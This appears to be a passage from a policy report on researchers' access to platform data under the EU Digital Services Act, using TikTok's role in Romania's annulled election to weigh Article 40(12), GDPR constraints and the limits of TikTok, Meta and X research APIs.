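The campaign group Global Witness tested TikTok's "For You" feed and found that it strongly favoured Georgescu over his rival Elena Lasconi. Albert considers it unclear how much of the difference was caused by hostile actors and how much by users' own behaviour. Georgescu had just won the most votes, and people may have watched his videos for longer. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) makes a similar claim in its title, but the skew alone would not reveal its cause there either. To distinguish between genuine popularity, fake engagement and a preference built into the system, an auditor needs the ranking signals for individual impressions.

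A causal effect on votes is much harder to show, because people who already like a candidate watch more of the candidate's videos. If 40% of those who saw Georgescu's videos voted for him and 15% of the others did, prior support could explain the whole difference. An auditor needs two groups that differ only in what the platform showed them, and the reliable way to get them is to assign people at random.

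The groups also have to be very large. About 9.4 million people voted in the annulled first round, according to the title of AUR's report, so one percentage point was about 94,000 votes, which could easily matter in a close race. A researcher needs roughly 28,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in support for a candidate on about 23%, at the usual 5% significance level. An ordinary opinion poll has one or two thousand people. Because ballots are secret, the researcher must also ask people how they voted and rely on them to answer honestly.

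Nobody can run an experiment on an election that is already over, and it would be unethical to show covert propaganda to a random half of the voters. A platform can, however, randomly give some users a feed with less political content or stronger protection against fake engagement, and link the results to surveys. An auditor could also use records of the platform's routine product tests, if the platform kept them.

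An auditor who uses results from an experiment that the platform controls also needs a dated log of changes to the platform's algorithms. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, describe a project on the 2020 US election in which Meta worked with two dozen prominent academics. A later independent analysis found that the resulting research had made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally are, because it did not disclose temporary changes to the algorithms around the election. Randomisation can't protect against this, because the treatment and control groups may both be using an unusual version of the service.

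Auditors can also misjudge the effect of a platform's countermeasures. In research on the 2020 US election, Zannettou found that tweets with warning labels received more engagement than tweets without them. Twitter may have labelled mainly tweets that were already spreading, so this difference doesn't show that the labels attracted attention. With the exact time of each label and the engagement before and after it, a researcher could at least check whether the growth slowed. The table therefore includes the views at the moment the platform acted as well as the final total.

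The DSA doesn't require proof that votes changed, because Article 34 covers "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on elections. The Commission is investigating whether TikTok assessed and reduced the risk diligently. Evidence that covert networks could reliably exploit the recommender system, and that TikTok reacted slowly, might be enough even if the networks swayed no one. Showing that manipulation decided the election would require the full causal evidence, and Albert concludes that nobody can know whether stronger measures would have changed the result.

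### What researchers can show that TikTok holds

Researchers must name the internal data they want without being able to see what a platform holds, so Goanta and colleagues searched TikTok's own documents for clues. If its privacy policy mentions that TikTok infers users' age range and interests, for instance, the company would struggle to deny having such data. Other documents were more useful for data that aren't about individuals, such as suggested search terms.

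They then checked whether researchers could get each item, either from the TikTok Research API or through data donation, in which users download and share their own data. They found no access to data on recommendations or moderation. Some other items were available only in part. For example, a donated viewing history includes videos that friends sent in private messages along with those that TikTok recommended, so researchers can't tell from it alone what the recommender system did. Donation also requires researchers to find the right people, and those who ran a covert campaign are unlikely to donate their data.

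Goanta and colleagues compared documents and did not attempt the audit, so their list is a minimum. It includes recommendation outputs and visibility logs, but a researcher who received these only for Georgescu's videos could not calculate amplification. An access request should therefore also cover the same fields and dates for the other candidates, as a comparison group.

### How the needs differ for minors and illegal content

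An audit of risks to minors often needs to follow one child's experience over time. In November 2026, separately from the election case, the European Commission issued preliminary findings on what it calls TikTok's "rabbit hole effect". *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* states that the feed recommends more of a type of content the more a user interacts with it. The Commission is concerned about endless and repeated exposure to videos about, for example, sadness or body image.

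A single sad video may do no harm, and national view totals would hide the problem, so the auditor needs the sequence of videos that TikTok showed each user, how long the user watched each one, and a reliable indication of the user's age. The auditor could usefully compare these users with others of the same age who started with different interests or had a safety feature switched on. These records reveal a good deal about vulnerable children, so the case for keeping them in a secure system is much stronger than it is for a politician's public videos. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the issues, but the Commission's investigators found that the company had not analysed them properly.

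An audit of illegal content depends more on individual items. The auditor has to see the post or product listing, decide whether it breaks the law of the country concerned, and know how long it stayed up and how many people saw it or bought from it. Checking whether a product is dangerous may require ordering and testing one. A random sample of all listings is better than a collection of complaints, because people complain only about what they notice. But the auditor usually does not need to show that the content caused harm, because a marketplace that leaves unsafe chargers on sale for three weeks has a problem even if no one can trace a fire to them.

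## Which public data must platforms share, and why do they limit it?

Some of the data that an election audit needs is visible to anyone who opens a platform, and Article 40(12) of the DSA obliges platforms to share it with researchers. This duty has applied since February 2024 (Seiling, Iglesias Keller et al., 2025, *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*). Researchers and platforms still disagree about how much data this covers, because the Act does not define "publicly accessible" and platforms have reasons to prefer a narrow definition.

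### What Article 40(12) requires

To qualify, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them, be able to keep the data secure, and show that the data and time period they ask for are necessary and proportionate. They do not have to belong to a university, and, unlike vetted researchers, they do not have to publish their results free of charge. The Act does not define "researcher", so it is unclear whether a newspaper's data team, for example, would qualify.

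The platform decides whether an applicant qualifies, or appoints another institution to decide. Seiling and colleagues found 8 questions on Snap's application form and 55 on Meta's, which also asked for the applicant's date of birth. Article 40(12) sets no condition on where researchers live, but some researchers reported that platforms had rejected them for living outside the EU. Others described long exchanges in which the platform repeatedly asked them to narrow their purpose and their data. The proportionality condition allows this, since platforms can always ask why a researcher needs three months of posts rather than two.

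Researchers may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU, but they don't have to be based there. A team in Brazil may study a Romanian election, while a study of a Brazilian election would qualify under Article 40(12) only if the team could show a connection to risks in the EU. *Seeing in the dark* (Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale, 2026), a legal article on Article 40, reports criticism that this limit excludes valuable research. A study of how vaccine rumours spread on Facebook would qualify, but one that uses people's posts about their symptoms to spot an epidemic early probably would not, because the platform isn't the source of the danger.

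Platforms must give access "without undue delay", but the Act sets no specific deadline. The phrase could refer to the decision on an application or to the delivery of each post, and an auditor needs both to be quick. If approval takes four months, a researcher who applies when a government calls an election will probably start collecting data after the vote.

The duty includes real-time data "where technically possible". Platforms deliver new posts to millions of phones within seconds, so a platform would struggle to argue that it can't also send them to researchers in real time. It would have a better case for not sharing a statistic in real time if its systems recalculate that statistic only every few hours. The Act doesn't specify who has to prove that real-time sharing is technically impossible.

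The Act also does not specify the form of access. Botero Arcila and colleagues infer that platforms should set up an API. Seiling and colleagues report that, in practice, platforms' methods range from search pages and ready-made datasets to secure research environments and permission to scrape.

### What does "publicly accessible" mean?

Article 40(12) covers data that is "publicly accessible in their online interface". That phrase can be read in at least four ways. The table shows what each reading would give a researcher studying a single election video.

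| Reading | What the researcher would get |
|---|---|
| What a logged-out visitor sees | The video, its caption and its totals, if the platform shows them without a login |
| What any logged-in user sees | Also comments, search results and warning labels that appear only after login |
| Everything the platform sends to a user's device | Also details that the app receives but doesn't display, which might include an exact time of posting or a code for limited reach |
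| Posts since deleted | Also the video and its details after the user or the platform has taken it down |

Defining public data as what people can see without logging in draws the clearest line, and it protects people who thought they were speaking only to other users. It also fits the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025), a proposal by experts from research, civil society and journalism, which describes public platform data as what "anyone can access". But "anyone" could include a person who first has to open a free account. If it doesn't, a platform can shrink its legal duty by moving more pages behind a login.

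The wording of the Act favours the logged-in reading. It defines an online interface as any software, including mobile apps, and most people use TikTok or Instagram in an app while logged in. The preamble also treats information behind a registration page as available to the public if the platform admits people automatically. That passage explains a different term, "dissemination to the public", but it would be odd to apply a stricter test to researchers than to everyone else. The preamble's test would exclude private accounts and Facebook groups whose administrators approve each member.

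The device reading is more contentious because an app usually receives more information with each post than it displays. A platform can argue that people see only the interface, and that engineers include the rest for technical reasons. A researcher can answer that the platform chose to send that information to every user, and that a moderately skilled user can read it.

Seiling and colleagues also distinguish between data that outsiders can already obtain by other means and data that they cannot. Their examples of obtainable data that platforms withhold from researchers include content labels and limits on a post's visibility. They suggest that researchers could request such data and prove to a regulator that it is accessible, giving the regulator grounds to compel the platform to supply it under Article 40(12). This argument would be most convincing for details that are the same for every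 viewer, such as a label. It would be less convincing for recommendations computed for one person, because sending them to that person's phone hardly makes them public.

The case for access under Article 40(12) is weakest for deleted posts, because the provision covers data that "is" publicly accessible, and a post that moderators have removed no longer is. If the platform provides real-time access, a researcher may already have collected the post before its removal. Data protection law then determines whether the researcher may keep it. A researcher who starts after the removal would normally have to request the post as non-public data under Article 40(4).

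### How much public data does an audit need?

Neither the DSA nor the Commission's detailed rules on non-public data define "data", as Annabell (2026) notes in *Regulating a floating signifier*. A "floating signifier" is a term with no fixed meaning, which rival groups try to define in their own way. Annabell studied ten responses to the Commission's consultation on those rules, covering 15 of the 25 services then designated. Booking.com and Amazon wanted "data" to mean only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving researchers raw data at all.

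These companies were discussing Article 40(4), but the same word appears in Article 40(12). If it meant only numbers, a researcher could learn that a video about Călin Georgescu had 9,000 comments but couldn't read them, and so couldn't tell supporters from critics. A platform might defend this reading by citing the Act's preamble, which mentions "aggregated interactions" with content from public pages, groups and figures, but only as an example of public data. Annabell argues that the narrow meaning would also favour computational research over the humanities and qualitative social science. Someone who studies how nationalists talk about Europe may need to watch two hundred videos closely, which they couldn't do with counts alone.

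Botero Arcila and colleagues argue for breadth on different grounds. They think researchers need "system-level data", which describes how a whole platform behaved over a period. In their view, the posts matching a list of keywords are seldom enough, partly because researchers can't choose the right keywords before they understand the problem. For example, the Romanian influencers praised an ideal candidate without giving a name, so a search for any candidate's name would have missed their posts.

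Another reason is that some risks, such as polarisation, are properties of a population. A researcher can call a user's views extreme only by comparing them with everyone else's. In the United States, a single scale from liberal to conservative captures much of the difference in people's views. In France, attitudes to elites and to the EU also matter, and they do not closely follow the left-right divide. European researchers therefore often need data on a broad range of users just to discover which divisions to measure.

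Botero Arcila and colleagues write mainly about non-public data, but requests for public data must also be necessary and proportionate. They show why a broad request can be necessary, but their argument is less useful for setting limits, because any researcher can claim not to know what the data may contain. They accept that narrower requests may be enough when the researcher already knows the risk well. For many audits, a random sample of all public posts in one country would be a sensible compromise. It would include posts that no keyword search would find, and a sample of 50,000 posts would intrude on far fewer people than a copy of the whole platform.

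The Knight-Georgetown Institute instead starts from the accounts and posts with the most influence. A family photo seen by a handful of followers shouldn't have the same treatment as a head of state's announcement. The proposal covers four categories:

- posts from anyone that achieve exceptional reach or engagement;
- accounts of elected officials, candidates, political parties and government institutions;
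- accounts of celebrities, journalists, civic leaders and other public figures with outsized influence;
- business accounts, advertising and other promoted content.

It also measures influence within a country or language as well as worldwide. This matters for smaller elections, because a video with 200,000 views may be trivial on TikTok as a whole but still reach a large share of Moldova's population. Platforms would supply the data through a regularly updated interface, answer tailored requests, and let researchers collect data independently to check what the platform gives them.

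These categories would serve an audit of what candidates said and which videos went viral, but they would be much less useful for auditing covert coordination. If four hundred new accounts commented on a viral video in its first minutes, the data would include the video but might omit the accounts, because none of them was influential alone. The institute calls its list "a floor, not a ceiling", but that minimum is too low for auditing election manipulation.

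### Privacy after Cambridge Analytica

Platforms cite privacy as a reason to limit data sharing, and Facebook's history gives it good reason to examine academics' requests closely. In 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained Facebook data through a researcher at Cambridge University. About 270,000 people had installed the researcher's quiz app, and Facebook had let the app collect information about their friends as well. Facebook estimated that the app had collected data on as many as 87 million people in total. In 2019 the company agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty in the United States over its privacy practices.

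Public posts can be sensitive too. If someone uses a local page to comment on a strike, a clinic and a mosque, a researcher who collects all three comments can build a profile that the person never meant to publish.

Most of the Cambridge Analytica data came from users' friends, who had not agreed to share it, through permissions Facebook had built into its system. Article 40(12) doesn't give researchers access to that kind of data. It also requires them to be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data they receive, conditions that an academic supplying a political consultancy would have had difficulty meeting. The case therefore supports checking applicants and enforcing the conditions, but it gives little reason to refuse access to a politician's public videos.

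The Knight-Georgetown Institute adds that platforms restrict researchers while companies increasingly profit from public data through advertising, data brokers and AI training. This casts doubt on the companies' motives, but the person with the three comments still gains nothing from having another organisation hold them. The institute concedes that even its own narrower categories reduce the privacy risk but don't eliminate it.

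### What data protection law permits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data even when the person has posted it publicly, so platforms and researchers both need a legal basis for handling it. On 17 September 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The guidelines have chapters on advertising, recommender systems, minors and risk assessment, but none on researchers' access under Article 40. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) acknowledges the gap and promises to deal with Article 40 separately. Its work programme for 2026–2027 (EDPB, 2026), adopted earlier, in February, includes no item specifically on Article 40.

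Under the guidelines, the DSA and the GDPR have equal rank, and regulators must interpret them so that they fit together. A platform therefore can't treat the GDPR as overriding Article 40(12), and researchers who rely on that article must still comply with the GDPR. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), commenting on the draft guidelines, explained that the DSA creates no new legal basis for using personal data, but that the GDPR's "legal obligation" basis can cover use that is strictly necessary to fulfil an express duty under the DSA.

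Sharing public data with a qualified researcher should fall under that basis, but it is unclear exactly where the duty ends. If a platform supplies a field that a court later decides was not "publicly accessible", it may have shared personal data without a legal obligation to do so, and would need another basis. If it withholds the field, it risks breaching the DSA. Cautious privacy lawyers will tend to recommend the narrow reading. A clear definition from the Commission or the courts would remove this reason for refusal, whether a platform is sincerely concerned or using the uncertainty as an excuse.

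The researchers' side is clearer, thanks to the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), which the board adopted in April 2026 as a draft for consultation. They don't discuss the DSA, but they explain the GDPR's special rules for research, which apply only to scientific work. The draft uses six factors to assess whether a project qualifies. A project that meets all six is presumed to be research, while others have to justify the label. A non-profit watchdog could therefore qualify under Article 40(12) and still have to show that its project is scientific before using the GDPR's research exceptions.

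Under the draft, researchers can often rely on a "legitimate interest", because genuine research carries significant weight against the interests of the people whose data they use. *Without Prejudice to What?*, Wünschelbaum's commentary on how the EU's digital laws fit together, further argues that other legislation shapes both which interests count as legitimate and what people can reasonably expect to happen to their data. Article 40(12) expressly provides for research on public posts, so in law people should expect it, although most users have probably never heard of Article 40.

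Political opinions need more care, because the GDPR places them in a special category with health and religion. Researchers may use such data if the person has "manifestly made" it public, for example on social media. A post that reads "I'm voting for Lasconi" would normally meet this condition. An estimate that someone is right-wing, based on which newspapers they share, probably would not, because that person has made only the links public. The researcher would then need explicit consent or a specific EU or national law with suitable safeguards.

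The EDPB also expects researchers to use anonymous data where it is good enough, and otherwise to replace names with codes where they can. Researchers must tell the people whose data they use about the research unless an exception applies, such as when contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. A team with posts from 300,000 accounts could plausibly claim that exception, but a team studying forty candidates could not.

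### Deleted posts

Platforms have a reasonable argument for requiring researchers to delete what users delete. A user who takes down an embarrassing video expects it to disappear. If fifty research groups keep copies, deleting the video removes it only from the platform, and one careless group can make it public again years later.

According to the EDPB, data protection law lets researchers refuse a person's request for erasure if deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it, and if they have adopted appropriate safeguards. Losing a few posts would make little difference to a study of how long campaign videos usually are, but deleted posts may be most of the evidence in a study of a covert network that wiped its accounts after the vote. The exception lets researchers keep data they already hold, but it doesn't oblige a platform to supply a copy of something that is no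 longer public.

The argument from users' choice also fails for many missing posts because the platform removed them, not the users, though those users may still have privacy interests. For posts that users did delete, a platform could share the time of posting, the time of deletion and the final view count without revealing the content or the user's name, so that auditors would at least know how much was missing.

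### Trade secrets, misuse and cost

The trade-secret argument for limiting access is stronger for a whole collection of public data than for a single view count, because EU law can protect a compilation as a secret even if outsiders know its individual parts. With a minute-by-minute record of every public post, a competitor might work out how much more weight TikTok's recommender system gives to comments than to shares, or use the videos to train an AI model.

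However, competitors don't qualify under Article 40(12), and researchers can use the data only to study systemic risks. Botero Arcila and colleagues also point to the preamble, under which commercial interests should not lead platforms to refuse data that the research needs. For non-public data, Article 40(5) lets a platform ask the regulator to amend a request that threatens trade secrets or security. Article 40(12) has no such procedure, presumably because lawmakers thought there was little left to protect once the data was public.

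The risk of misuse is more serious for some data fields than for others. A record of which posts a platform has quietly restricted would help a spam network learn how to avoid restriction. The network can already learn part of this from its own view counts, but it would learn faster from a complete record. Platforms could reduce the risk by verifying applicants' identities and delaying the release of the most sensitive fields. If they refused to release these fields at all, they would hide their own decisions from researchers as well as the spammers' methods.

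According to Annabell, Meta also questioned whether researchers are competent to handle the data. Some researchers will certainly misinterpret it, but platforms can prevent many mistakes by documenting how they calculate each field. Other researchers can correct a published error only if they also have access to the data.

Meta argued that providers shouldn't have to create data, for example by installing new software to log events. That is reasonable for an exposure log that a company has never kept, because building new systems costs money. It is much less persuasive for public data, which already exists and which the platform already delivers to its users. Seiling and colleagues note that companies have also long offered commercial access through APIs. A platform that finds a research API too expensive could let researchers collect public pages themselves, so its complaint about cost is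 not very convincing if it also forbids scraping.

### Surveillance of political speech

Some critics object to data sharing on free-speech grounds. They worry less about the platforms' interests than about what governments might do with an organised archive of political posts. A study of disinformation can easily produce a list of citizens who spread it. If people expect the authorities to obtain such lists, some will stop discussing migration or the war in Ukraine, even where their posts would have been legal.

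Polarisation research illustrates this concern. Botero Arcila and colleagues want researchers to be able to place large numbers of users on political scales, which is also what a government would do to identify its opponents. They cite research by Faverjon and Ramaciotti showing that recommender models can learn whether users lean left or right from their preferred news outlets alone. Someone could therefore infer the political leanings of users who have never posted a political opinion.

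Article 40(12) offers limited protection against this. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, but the Act does not require them to be independent of governments. An institute funded by a ruling party could meet the condition as long as it discloses the funding. Because applicants can live anywhere, a university in an authoritarian country could also apply. However, the GDPR restricts sending personal data outside the European Economic Area, which would give the platform grounds to demand further safeguards.

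Police can already read public posts and governments can buy data from brokers, but a database that researchers have cleaned, sorted and labelled by political leaning is far more useful to an investigator than scattered posts. Researchers can limit the danger by publishing only group totals and deleting the individual estimates once they have calculated those totals.

Free-speech advocates also have a strong interest in access. If TikTok reduced the reach of lawful videos about one party, the people who posted them might notice only a drop in views. Researchers with public labels and view counts for all parties could look for a pattern, and would have better evidence if visibility limits counted as public data. Refusing access would protect users from one kind of interference with their speech, but would make it harder to detect when a platform reduces the reach of lawful posts.

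The conflict is hardest to avoid when an audit looks for covert accounts, because they are designed to look like ordinary citizens' accounts and the researcher has to examine both. Coded account names help because they let a researcher see that account 4817 posted within three seconds of account 9022 sixty times without knowing who runs either. But if the researcher quotes one of the posts in a publication, anyone may be able to find its author by searching for the words online.

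## What do the research APIs allow?

Until 2023, academics could study Twitter (now X) through a free research API. After Elon Musk bought the company, it replaced free access with paid plans. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* (Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux, 2025) puts the price of the top plan at about $42,000 a month. Researchers who studied Facebook relied heavily on CrowdTangle, Meta's tool for tracking public posts, until Meta closed it in August 2024, about three months before the presidential elections in the United States and Romania. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online Harms* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a growing gap since then between the demand for independent evidence about platforms and researchers' ability to produce it.

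TikTok opened its Research API to American academics in February 2023 and to European academics that August. The Meta Content Library, which replaced CrowdTangle, left its test phase in December 2023. Both are free, but have detailed rules about what data researchers can retrieve, how quickly they can retrieve it, and what they may do with it.

### TikTok

TikTok accepts researchers at non-profit institutions who apply with a specific project. As of May 2024, it also required approval from the institution's ethics committee. According to TikTok's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the principal researcher can add up to nine collaborators, but the organisation shares one quota of 1,000 requests and 100,000 records a day. A record is a single item, such as a video or a comment, and each request returns at most 100 records. TikTok says it can't grant exceptions.

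A search that finds only three videos still uses a whole request from the daily quota. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Issues with the TikTok Research API and its effect on researchers* describes requests for older videos, particularly from 2021 to mid-2022, that returned server errors instead of results but still counted towards the quota.

TikTok's research API covers public accounts, except those of users under 18. According to TikTok's *Changelog*, the company extended it on 26 February 2026 to all public videos, including those it does not allow in the "For You" feed. This helps auditors, who will often want to know what TikTok chose not to recommend. It also complicates comparisons over time, because an apparent rise in borderline videos between 2025 and 2026 may only reflect the wider coverage.

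New videos can take up to 48 hours to appear, and view counts can take up to ten days to update. With these delays, a researcher who looked up a campaign video on 24 November 2024, the day of Romania's first-round vote, might have received a view count from 14 November. A video posted the day before the vote might not have appeared until the day after it.

TikTok also requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything the API no longer returns (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026, *Platforms' Research API Data Access*). This contractual rule is stricter than EU data protection law, which in some cases lets researchers keep data they need. If TikTok removed a covert network two weeks before a vote, researchers who had collected the network's posts would have to delete them at the next refresh.

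Some applicants receive a different product. KInIT's *Exploring TikTok’s Virtual Compute Environment (VCE)* recounts how the Slovak research institute asked for the API and, after rejections and appeals, got only the VCE. This is TikTok's secure research environment, a remote system in which researchers must analyse the data and from which they can export only approved results. TikTok's *Getting Started* describes two stages:

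- In the test stage, the researcher explores a random sample of records that match a query. The guide gives the daily limit as 5,000 records in one place and 100,000 in another. Since April 2025 the sample has included only users with at least 25,000 followers.
- In the execution stage, the researcher submits a program that runs on all public data. TikTok checks the output and releases only aggregated results, such as averages, regression coefficients or word clouds.

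The second stage could be more useful than the API for estimating how common something is across a whole country, because the program can run on all public videos. It is poorly suited to finding covert accounts, because the researcher would develop the program on accounts with large followings, then run it on thousands of new accounts without being able to look at any it flagged. If the program wrongly flagged a group of enthusiastic students as a bot network, the researcher might not be able to tell from the totals.

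### Meta

The Meta Content Library consists of a web tool for browsing and an API for larger analyses. Universities and non-profit organisations qualify if research is a main purpose or core activity. CASD, a French secure data centre, reviews applications in two to three weeks, and Meta's own processing can take another two to three, according to Meta. Even a complete application could therefore take six weeks. Access then lasts two years.

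The library covers public Facebook pages, groups and events, larger public profiles, and most public Instagram accounts, along with comments. Meta's *Overview* lists several exclusions. Age-restricted posts may be missing because Meta doesn't consider them publicly accessible. Instagram posts that Meta or the account holder has restricted to certain locations are also missing. The library also leaves out China, North Korea, South Korea and Togo. Instagram stories, which normally vanish after a day, appear only if the owner saves them as "highlights", and then only after 48 hours.

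Meta adds posts to the library's search index as people create or edit them, but a new account and its posts can take up to four days to appear, as Bekavac and Mayer note. An account opened on the Wednesday before a Sunday election might not show up until polling day.

Finding a particular post can be difficult too. A researcher who sees a suspicious video on Instagram can't look it up in the library by its web address, and the library's ID numbers differ from Instagram's. The researcher has to search for the account or for words in the post, which is awkward if the video has no caption and the account has since changed its name.

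Meta's view counts are more up to date than TikTok's. Meta refreshes an Instagram post's view count about once a day if the post is less than 180 days old and has gained more than ten views that day, and otherwise every three to five days. Meta's *Frequently asked questions*, however, gives a maximum delay of 17 days. The library shows no count for posts with fewer than 100 views. It counts a view when a post has been on screen for a quarter of a second, and includes repeated views by the same account. Instagram's public counter defines views differently, so a discrepancy between the two counts isn't necessarily an error.

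Researchers who use the API must work either in Meta's Secure Research Environment, which is free, or in an approved equivalent at the University of Michigan. They can export tables, charts, code and statistics, but not the posts themselves. The web tool lets some researchers download posts from larger accounts. The minimum is 100 followers according to Meta's *Data dictionary* as of July 2026, but 25,000 according to an overview page that Meta updated in April and still had online in November.

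These restrictions protect users, and they would have stopped the researcher in the Cambridge Analytica case from taking millions of profiles. They also make published results harder to check. A second team has to apply for access and run the same queries again because the first team can't share its dataset, and by then some of the posts may have disappeared.

Meta wipes researchers' data from its Secure Research Environment on the first day of every month. Meta's *Data deletion* exempts approved projects on systemic risks in the EU. The application form asks whether the research concerns such risks, and the exemption makes that answer especially important. But the exemption may not cover Meta's other deletion rules. Bekavac and Mayer report that Meta periodically sends researchers lists of posts that are no longer valid and requires them to certify that they have deleted those posts. Under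 its December 2025 terms, Meta can also demand deletion at any time.

Those terms also bar researchers from using the tools "for benchmarking purposes", which Meta could read as a ban on measuring how complete its library is. Meta may also end a researcher's access "for any or no reason". Cutting off a qualified researcher without a reason might well breach Article 40(12), but the researcher would lose access while a regulator considered the matter. Meta does not, however, ask to review manuscripts before publication.

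### Follower counts and reach

The Meta Content Library includes Instagram business and creator accounts of any size. Personal accounts must either be verified or have a minimum number of followers. According to Meta, the minimum was 50,000 in January 2024, 25,000 from April 2024, 1,000 from 11 November 2024 and 100 from 10 November 2025. The drop to 1,000 came six days after the US presidential election, but it probably still helped researchers study that election. Search results reflect the current state of the platform, according to Meta's *Search guide*, so election posts from newly included accounts could become retrievable if they were still online.

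Follower count was a reasonable guide to reach when people's feeds consisted mainly of posts from accounts they followed. But on Instagram's "Explore" page, a recommender system shows people posts from accounts they have never heard of. Bekavac and Mayer note that such systems routinely promote posts from small or new accounts. If a personal account with 60 followers falsely claimed that polling stations would close early, the library would omit the post even if 400,000 people saw it. It would include a holiday photo seen by only 40 people if the photo's owner had 150 followers.

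The threshold also makes covert networks easy to hide. New accounts start with no followers, and an operator could keep each personal account below 100 followers and still reach an audience through the recommender system or comments under popular posts.

Meta has a fair privacy argument for some minimum, but it is much weaker once Instagram has shown a post to hundreds of thousands of strangers. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's proposal includes a threshold based on each post's reach, which would let researchers find the false claim about polling stations. Meta already counts views, so it wouldn't need to collect new data.

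### X

X charges for its general API by the item. This pricing replaced fixed plans at $200 and $5,000, according to *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026). X's list of intended uses includes hobby projects and commercial prototypes but doesn't mention research.

In July 2026, X charged half a cent for each post and one cent for each user profile. A study of 1 million posts by 200,000 people would cost $7,000 at those prices. In November 2026, X limited pay-per-use customers to 3 million posts a month, which would cost $15,000 at the July price. Anyone who needs more has to buy an enterprise plan. X's *How billing works* says that prices may differ between recent and archived posts, so a study of the same size about an election in 2024 could cost more or less than $7,000.

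This is much cheaper than $42,000 a month and makes small projects affordable. A team can now examine 20,000 posts about one candidate for only $100. But the price discourages the broad, exploratory collection that an auditor needs when the right keywords aren't yet clear. Researchers also have to pay again to see how a post's view count changes from day to day.

X's paid service includes a stream of new posts that match a filter, whereas researchers using TikTok's API may wait two days for new data. X would therefore find it hard to argue that the real-time access in Article 40(12) is technically impossible.

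### The main limits

| Interface | Rule | Figure | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Research API | Quota for the whole organisation | 1,000 requests and 100,000 records a day | 10 March 2026 |
| | Delay before a new video appears | Up to 48 hours | 10 March 2026 |
| | Age of view counts | Up to 10 days | 10 March 2026 |
| | Refreshing and deleting data | At least every 30 days | 13 January 2026 |
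| Meta Content Library | Minimum for personal Instagram accounts | 100 followers, unless verified | 27 July 2026 |
| | Quota for each researcher | 500,000 records and 500,000 comments in any seven days | 24 June 2026 |
| | Speed of ordinary searches | 60 a minute | 24 June 2026 |
| | Delay before a new account appears | Up to 4 days | 13 January 2026 |
| | Refreshing of Instagram view counts | Daily for active recent posts, otherwise every 3–5 days | 6 March 2026 |
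| | Automatic deletion in Meta's own environment | Monthly, except for EU systemic-risk projects | 27 June 2026 |
| X API | Price | $0.005 a post, $0.01 a user profile | 6 July 2026 |
| | Pay-per-use limit | 3 million posts a month | 25 November 2026 |

### How far the quotas go

Comments are the most obvious problem. The most popular post in Bekavac and Mayer's study of TikTok and Instagram had about 3.2 million comments. Meta's *Rate limiting and query budgeting* limits each researcher to 500,000 comments in any seven days, so collecting that many would take one researcher at least six weeks. On TikTok it would take 32 days and use the organisation's entire quota. On X, 3.2 million replies would cost $16,000 and exceed the monthly limit.

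Because Meta's limit applies to each researcher, seven colleagues could in principle collect the comments within a week. But they might need Meta's permission to combine the results, since its terms require permission even for combining Meta's data with other Meta data.

Few auditors need every comment. A random sample of 5,000 would be enough to estimate how many commenters support a candidate. Sampling works much less well for detecting coordination, because the auditor looks for pairs of accounts that comment within seconds of each other. A random sample of 500,000 of the 3.2 million comments would include both comments from only about 2.4% of such pairs.

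Meta's limit on ordinary searches is high enough to look up every post a research account sees. Bekavac and Mayer's research accounts saw 200 to 300 posts a day, in sessions of about an hour. At 200 a day, one account sees 1,400 posts a week. Ordinary searches are limited to 60 a minute, so looking up all 1,400 would take about 23 minutes. Bekavac and Mayer give Meta's limit as 1,000 queries a week, which would be too few, but as of June 2026 Meta applied that limit only to queries that retrieve photos or videos in an approved outside environment, such as the one in Michigan.

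The old calculation still applies to a researcher in Michigan who needs the images and has to find each post separately. An election auditor may well need them, since the caption of a video praising an unnamed ideal candidate may reveal nothing. In most other cases, matching the post on the screen to its record in the library will take longer than waiting for the quota.

TikTok's research API allows lookups by video ID, which appears in the video's web address. Its limit of 1,000 requests a day would cover five accounts that each see 200 videos a day, even if each video needed a separate request.

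### What an election auditor gets

The research APIs are most useful to election auditors for finding out what people posted. Researchers can search by text, date, hashtag and account, and the quotas are large enough for many national studies. The main gaps are deleted posts, live broadcasts, minors' accounts on TikTok, and small personal accounts on Instagram.

The APIs provide less information about who saw the posts. Researchers get total views but no breakdown by the viewers' age or region, and no history of how the total changed. They can build a history by retrieving the same posts every day. For 20,000 posts, this would use 140,000 of the 500,000 records Meta allows each week, or cost $100 a day on X. Meta also supplies the date on which it last refreshed each count, so researchers can tell whether a count predates the vote. On TikTok, daily retrieval may return the same outdated count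 for more than a week.

To look for coordination, auditors can compare when accounts post and comment. TikTok also lets them retrieve up to 2 million records a day from lists of followers, under a separate limit. This data is enough to find accounts that behave suspiciously alike, but only the platform has the device and connection records that could show whether one person runs them.

The payment data covers mainly what people have declared. Meta marks posts as "branded content" when a business partner has compensated the creator, but payments that influencers hide are unlikely to be included. Researchers also can't see much of what a platform did about a post. Bekavac and Mayer found that the TikTok and Meta interfaces both omit fields that appear to record fact-checks, warnings or reduced distribution, even though the platforms send such fields to users' devices.

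The research APIs provide almost no data on amplification or effects on voters. They contain no ranking signals and no record of what each person saw. Researchers could try to fill part of the gap by surveying several thousand voters about their opinions, asking for their usernames, and comparing their answers with their public posts. But TikTok's terms prohibit combining its data with outside information about individual users, and Meta requires permission to do so.

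## How much of what users see can researchers retrieve?

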